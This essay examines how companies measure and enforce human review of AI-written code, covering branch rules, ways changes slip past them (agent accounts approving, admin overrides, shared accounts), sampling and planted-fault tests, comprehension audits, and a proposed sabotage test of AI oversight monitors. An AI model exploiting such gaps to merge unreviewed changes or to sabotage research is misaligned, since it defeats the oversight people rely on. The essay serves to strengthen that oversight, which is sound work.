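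*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers AI-written pull requests to popular Python projects that received no comments. These pull requests made the code substantially more complex and added quality problems, but had little effect on the number of security holes that scanners could find. Merged and rejected pull requests were similar on these measures. Whoever decided which to merge apparently wasn't choosing based on this kind of quality, or was choosing based on something scanners don't detect, such as whether the project wanted the feature.

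*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Alam and colleagues, who found that 22.7% of the scanner-detected problems introduced by agents were still in the latest version of the code. It also cites Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those changes are corrections. Developers may leave code unmodified because it works well, or because they don't understand it well enough to change it.

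The most dramatic figures come from companies that sell tools to software teams. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 243% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* cites a Cortex report in which incidents per pull request rose by about 23% and pull requests per author rose by 20%. The first increase in incidents is about ten times the second, which suggests that the companies define incidents differently or have very different customers. Both compare levels of AI use or periods of time, and neither separates the effect of lower review coverage from the effects of AI-written code or faster development.

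ITPro also reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, found 1.7 times as many problems per pull request in 320 AI-assisted pull requests as in 150 human-written ones. CodeRabbit acknowledges that it had trouble confirming whether AI or a person wrote the code. If the ratio is right, it would be a reason to review more, but it describes the code that reviewers receive and doesn't show what happens when people review less.

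None of these sources compares incidents among similar changes with and without human review, and a company would need that comparison before letting coverage fall further. A steady incident rate per change isn't fully reassuring either, because if a company merges 3.1 times as many changes at the same rate, its customers will have 3.1 times as many incidents.

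## How coverage is enforced and audited

Once a company has decided which changes need a human reviewer, it can set its review platform to block those merges until the required reviewers approve them. Auditors can then look for changes that reached customers without going through this check, and for faults in the changes that reviewers approved.

### Rules that block a merge

A protected branch is a version of the code that people can change only under conditions the company has set. Most companies protect at least the main branch, which holds the shared codebase. GitHub and GitLab offer much the same conditions, though GitLab calls a pull request a merge request.

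| Rule | Effect on the login fix | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Require a pull request | Nobody can push the new line straight to the shared codebase | The pull request may have no reviewer |
| Require one approval | The account that opened the pull request can't approve it | The developer can approve it if her agent used its own account |
| Require a code owner's approval | Someone on the security team has to approve it | The file may be missing from the list of login code |
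| Cancel approvals after new edits | If the agent edits the fix after the approval, someone has to approve it again | The reviewer may approve the new version without reading it |
| Bar the last editor from approving | A colleague who corrects the line can't supply the approval himself | An agent and the person directing it may have separate accounts |

The last rule is needed because reviewers sometimes edit the change they are reviewing. If a colleague moves the misplaced line himself and then approves the change, nobody else has looked at the final version of that line. GitHub can require an approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest edit. GitLab can go further and refuse approvals from anyone who edited the change.

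Both versions fail when an agent pushes the last edit from its own account and the developer who prompted it approves. In 2025, GitHub closed this gap for its own coding agent by not letting the developer who asked for a change give the required approval. GitHub can do this because it knows who assigned the task. With another company's agent, the platform may be able to identify only the agent's account.

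The number of required approvals also doesn't reliably show how many people approved a change. Both platforms count approvals from accounts with the right permissions. On GitHub, Copilot's approval can count if the organisation has enabled a feature now in testing. An older setting, off by default, lets automated workflows approve pull requests, which GitHub's documentation warns could be a security risk. One person and one program could therefore satisfy a two-approval rule. A company that wants a person to approve can make a team of people the code owner, or add its own check that ignores approvals from AI accounts.

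### From the codebase to the live service

Branch rules protect the codebase, but they don't control what runs on the company's servers. An engineer with access to the servers could build a program from unreviewed code on her laptop and deploy it.

To prevent this, the company can link each step to the one before. Every saved version of the code has a fingerprint, a long number calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. A build system that engineers can't tamper with turns the code into a program and signs a record of the code's fingerprint. The deployment system runs the program only if the signature is valid and that version of the code came from the protected branch. Google has an internal check of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the system that runs Google's programs).

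Squash merging creates a new commit whose hash won't match the one the reviewer approved. The platform therefore has to record which approved pull request the new commit came from.

### Changes that go round the rules

It is better for an auditor to start from the running software and look for the approval of each change in it, because a list of approved pull requests leaves out any change that was deployed without approval.

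| Gap | How a change gets through | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator exceptions | An administrator overrides a rule, or switches it off for five minutes | The platform's log of overrides and rule changes, and the exceptions that managers agreed to |
| Emergency fixes | An engineer merges at 3 a.m. and promises a review later | Emergency merges and later reviews |
| Direct pushes | A developer pushes to a branch that nobody protected | Every edit in the release and every merged pull request |
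| Configuration changes | Someone changes how a program behaves through a settings page | The history of the settings and the approvals for them |
| Shared accounts | Two people, or a person and an agent, use one account | Approvals and the list of who controls each account |

Suppose a release contains 500 changes. The auditor matches 470 to a pull request that somebody approved before the merge, so human coverage is 94%. She has 26 exceptions to ask about: 12 emergency fixes, eight direct pushes and six administrator overrides. The remaining four changes match no record, and I would look at those first.

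Configuration is easy to leave out of review coverage because people often don't think of it as code. In July 2024, a faulty update to a data file read by CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike released such files separately from new versions of the software, and an automatic check had wrongly passed this one.

Shared accounts become a bigger problem as agents do more of the merging. Clinton writes that an internal version of Claude Tag, one of Anthropic's agents, merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers are responsible for final approval. The account that merged a change therefore doesn't show who decided to merge it. Anthropic gives every agent its own identity with only the permissions its job needs. It also logs each automated approval, action and message between agents so staff can trace decisions later.

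### What outside standards demand

Customers usually can't inspect a supplier's codebase, so they ask whether it meets a recognised standard. Three common ones treat human review very differently.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for building and changing software. Version 1.2 has four levels for source code, and only the highest requires two-party review. At that level, two trusted persons must agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. The person who submits the change can be one of the two, so a developer who submits her own work needs only one colleague's approval.

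When an agent submits the change under its own account, two different people have to review it. The developer who prompted the agent can be one of them. SLSA also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a tool that imports code from another codebase. A coding agent that can edit anything hardly fits this exemption, because the definition covers automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts.

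SOC 2 is an audit of a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. The criterion for change management, CC8.1, is that the company authorises, tests and approves changes. It doesn't specify a number of reviewers or require anyone to read the code. The company describes its own control, such as "another engineer approves every change", and the auditor checks a sample of changes to see whether the company followed it. A company could also pass with the control "an AI reviewer approves low-risk changes" if the auditor accepted that this met the criterion. A customer who cares about human review therefore has to check how the SOC 2 report describes the control.

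PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires code review. Under requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, a company must review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be automated. A manual review has to meet extra conditions. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the result. Requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for documented approval by "authorized parties" before a change goes live. The approver is presumably a person, but can approve the change without reading the code.

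The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't set a minimum number of reviewers for code changes. The EU Act will require that the people who oversee high-risk systems can understand what those systems can and can't do. It will also normally require at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The frameworks that labs have published don't appear to set a minimum number of reviewers either. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a published regime for frontier AI that makes evidence of human understanding a condition of continuing development, and found none.

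### How many changes to sample

If most changes merge without a person reading them, the company can have people review a random sample afterwards. If a share f of all changes is faulty, the probability that a sample of n changes contains at least one faulty change is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

This formula has the same form as the one for independent reviewers, with changes in place of reviewers. A sample of n changes has at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one if (1 − f)^n is no more than 0.05, where f is the fault rate. At a fault rate of 1%, the sample must contain at least 299 changes.

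But reviewers may miss the fault in a change they sample. If they catch a share c of the faults they see, f in the formula becomes f × c.

| Share of changes with a fault | Sample if reviewers catch every fault | Sample if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A company that merges 1,000 changes a week might have to read three weeks' output to find one example of a one-in-a-thousand fault, or six weeks' if reviewers miss half. The formula assumes a large pool. If exactly ten of one week's 1,000 changes are faulty, 258 are enough, because each change ruled out leaves fewer to search. Sampling can show that a process fails often, but it is a poor way to find rare faults, and those in login code may do the most damage.

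Finding no faults in a sample only puts an upper limit on the fault rate, and that limit depends on how many faults reviewers miss. If people review 299 changes and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, as long as its reviewers never miss a fault. If they miss half of the faults, the limit is about 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a risk classifier. In the earlier example, ten of the 810 unreviewed changes were actually high-risk. A random sample of 10% of the unreviewed changes would have about a 35% chance of including none of those ten.

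If people review more of the changes that look dangerous, the share of faulty changes in the sample is no longer an estimate of the share in the codebase. To get one, the analyst has to count each sampled change as many times as the number of changes it stands for. Suppose people review half of the changes rated risky and one in 20 of those rated safe:

| Group | Changes | Reviewed | Faulty | Each stands for | Estimated faulty changes |
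|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 100 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rated safe | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 6 | | 30 |

The raw fault rate is 6.3% (six faults in 95 changes). After reweighting, it is 3% (30 in 1,000), and most of the estimated faults are in the group the company thought was safe.

That last result depends on one faulty change. With slightly different luck, the reviewers would have found none in the safe group, and the estimate would have dropped to ten. Even then, a sample of 45 changes would have been too small to rule out a fault rate of 6% in that group. If the company never sampled the safe group, reweighting could not recover the missing information.

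### Testing the reviewers

These calculations depend on the catch rate, which a company can't learn from its ordinary records. To measure it, the company needs to test its reviewers, whether they are people or AI systems.

A new AI reviewer can start with a trial period, which Clinton calls shadow mode, in which it comments on changes but people still make every decision. The company can compare what the AI would have approved with what people approved, and investigate the disagreements. This comparison can't reveal faults that both the AI and the people missed. A short trial may also include too few faulty changes to estimate what share of them the AI catches. If 1% of changes are faulty, a trial of 300 changes will include only about three faulty ones.

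Testers can estimate how many faults a reviewer catches by planting known faults in a set of changes. They check which ones the reviewer reports, then remove all of them before anything merges. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. Catching 80 of 100 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to 71% to 87%.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults and report 40 real ones in the same code, the code probably had about 50 real faults, of which about ten remain. This holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Testers tend to plant faults they can imagine, so the number left is probably higher.

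The people in charge of the code need to agree in advance to tests that use deliberately flawed changes. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent such changes to the Linux kernel's maintainers without asking, to see whether they would notice. When this became fully known in 2021, the maintainers banned contributions from the university.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers. Testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment, and the company measures what percentage of the attempts its oversight systems detect. This measures whether anyone would notice sabotage, which a coverage figure can't do. However, a realistic copy is hard to build, the AI may behave differently in it, and the test doesn't show whether an AI system would try sabotage without instructions.

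### Tracing faults back to their reviews

Chan and colleagues also propose that a company take random samples of its AI-generated work, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with that review, and what defects anyone found, when they were found, and how serious they were. It would then report the defect rate and the time to discovery for each level of review, which is close to the comparison missing from the evidence on incidents.

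A fair comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes counts only defects found after the merge, because review itself uncovers defects. If reviewers found 30 defects in one group of changes and nobody reviewed the other group, the first group would look worse on a count of all defects. A company would also need to compare changes of similar risk, or choose at random which low-risk changes get a review.

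Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of their oversight metrics. Companies may define defects differently, and some may count a quick glance as a review while others count only a detailed audit. Checks designed around human mistakes may also catch fewer of AI's mistakes. Companies also have a reason to keep the results private, since they could be embarrassing.

A much easier first step on their list is to record which actions AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. For code, an outsider could learn from such a list which kinds of change can merge without human approval. Companies could also use software to track how much time their researchers spend checking AI output, although employees may object to screen monitoring.

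Bodkin and colleagues object that defect rates come too late, because they rise only after understanding has declined. They also see no agreed defect rate at which a company should stop and fix its process. They propose testing the people directly instead.

### Asking people to explain their work

In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to check whether they understand it. The audit covers a whole contribution, such as a new training method or a faster version of a system, which may include hundreds of pull requests.

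The auditors choose a contribution, at random or because something looks wrong, and study its code and history without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting that might last 90 minutes. Team members can use AI tools to find and display their work, but they have to answer the questions themselves. For every important question, at least one of them must know the answer and have known it when they approved the work.

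Bodkin and colleagues expect a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its decisions, but only a reasonable familiarity with the results. They don't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers often can't.

In a hypothetical case, auditors used this method to find that a team had reviewed every change to its program but was wrong about how the program ranked runs that stopped early.

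| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team can answer adequately on every important aspect | None, though the auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or an expert has just left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding | Releases that depend on the work stop until the team fixes the problem |
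| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same limits apply until it does |

A team can appeal to a review board, but any limits stay in place during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release software and has to roll back affected releases. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a failure, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

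Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits in a quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. A company could do that many, but it couldn't do enough to find a single badly understood system among hundreds, so auditors would also have to rely on warning signs.

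One objection is that teams will cram before an audit. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors can check the records for signs that someone understood the work earlier. Cramming doesn't worry me much, because a team that studies its code before an audit will at least understand it by the end. It would make the audit results less accurate more than it would weaken oversight.

A more serious problem is that an auditor who depends on a lab for income or access has a reason not to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the lab doesn't choose the auditor, but the arrangements so far are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic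 and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

The deepest disagreement is about whether people need to understand the code at all. Someone who expects AI reviewers to become more reliable than people will see the audits as an expensive delay. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that people should still be required to understand the code until somebody does. That seems right for frontier labs, where a flaw in the training code can end up in a model that is expensive to retrain. An ordinary online shop would find the cost of expert auditors much harder to justify.

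No lab has yet tried a comprehension audit, so the grading rules are untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot in which failing has no binding consequences. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully, so even a small chance of an audit might also make developers read more of what their agents write.

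### What outsiders have been able to verify

External reviews of Anthropic suggest what an outsider could learn about a lab's oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

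METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

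Anyone with access to a model can test it, but only a company's own records show who reviewed its private code. An auditor of review coverage would have to rely on those records. If they were incomplete or the company had miscounted, there would be little public evidence to check them against.

METR published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* keeps the criticism that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Publishing both versions lets readers see what a company corrected only after outside review.

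Since then, reviews have varied in how much evidence the reviewers could see and how much they could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the August report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR later had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, so readers know what they are taking on trust.

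Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. By that standard, review coverage should be easier to publish, since a competitor would learn little from knowing what share of changes people had read.

The labs have so far published more about monitoring their agents than about reviewing their code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

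A second system looks for problems afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see perhaps one in a million or fewer through this system.

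Automated review therefore covers 100% of the agents' actions, while human review through this system covers close to none. That isn't necessarily bad, since most transcripts probably contain nothing of interest and engineers see some of the work in other ways. But these figures count agents' actions rather than merged changes, so they don't show how many changes had a human reviewer. Anthropic's clearest statistic on code review is still the share of pull requests with substantive comments, which combines comments from people and the AI.

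Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its published metrics would make it slow down. Clinton doesn't give the size or weights of Anthropic's sample of automated approvals, or the number of faults people found in it, though some of these numbers may already exist. An outsider could combine them with a catch rate from the planted changes Clinton's team already uses to estimate how many faulty changes the AI reviewers let through.
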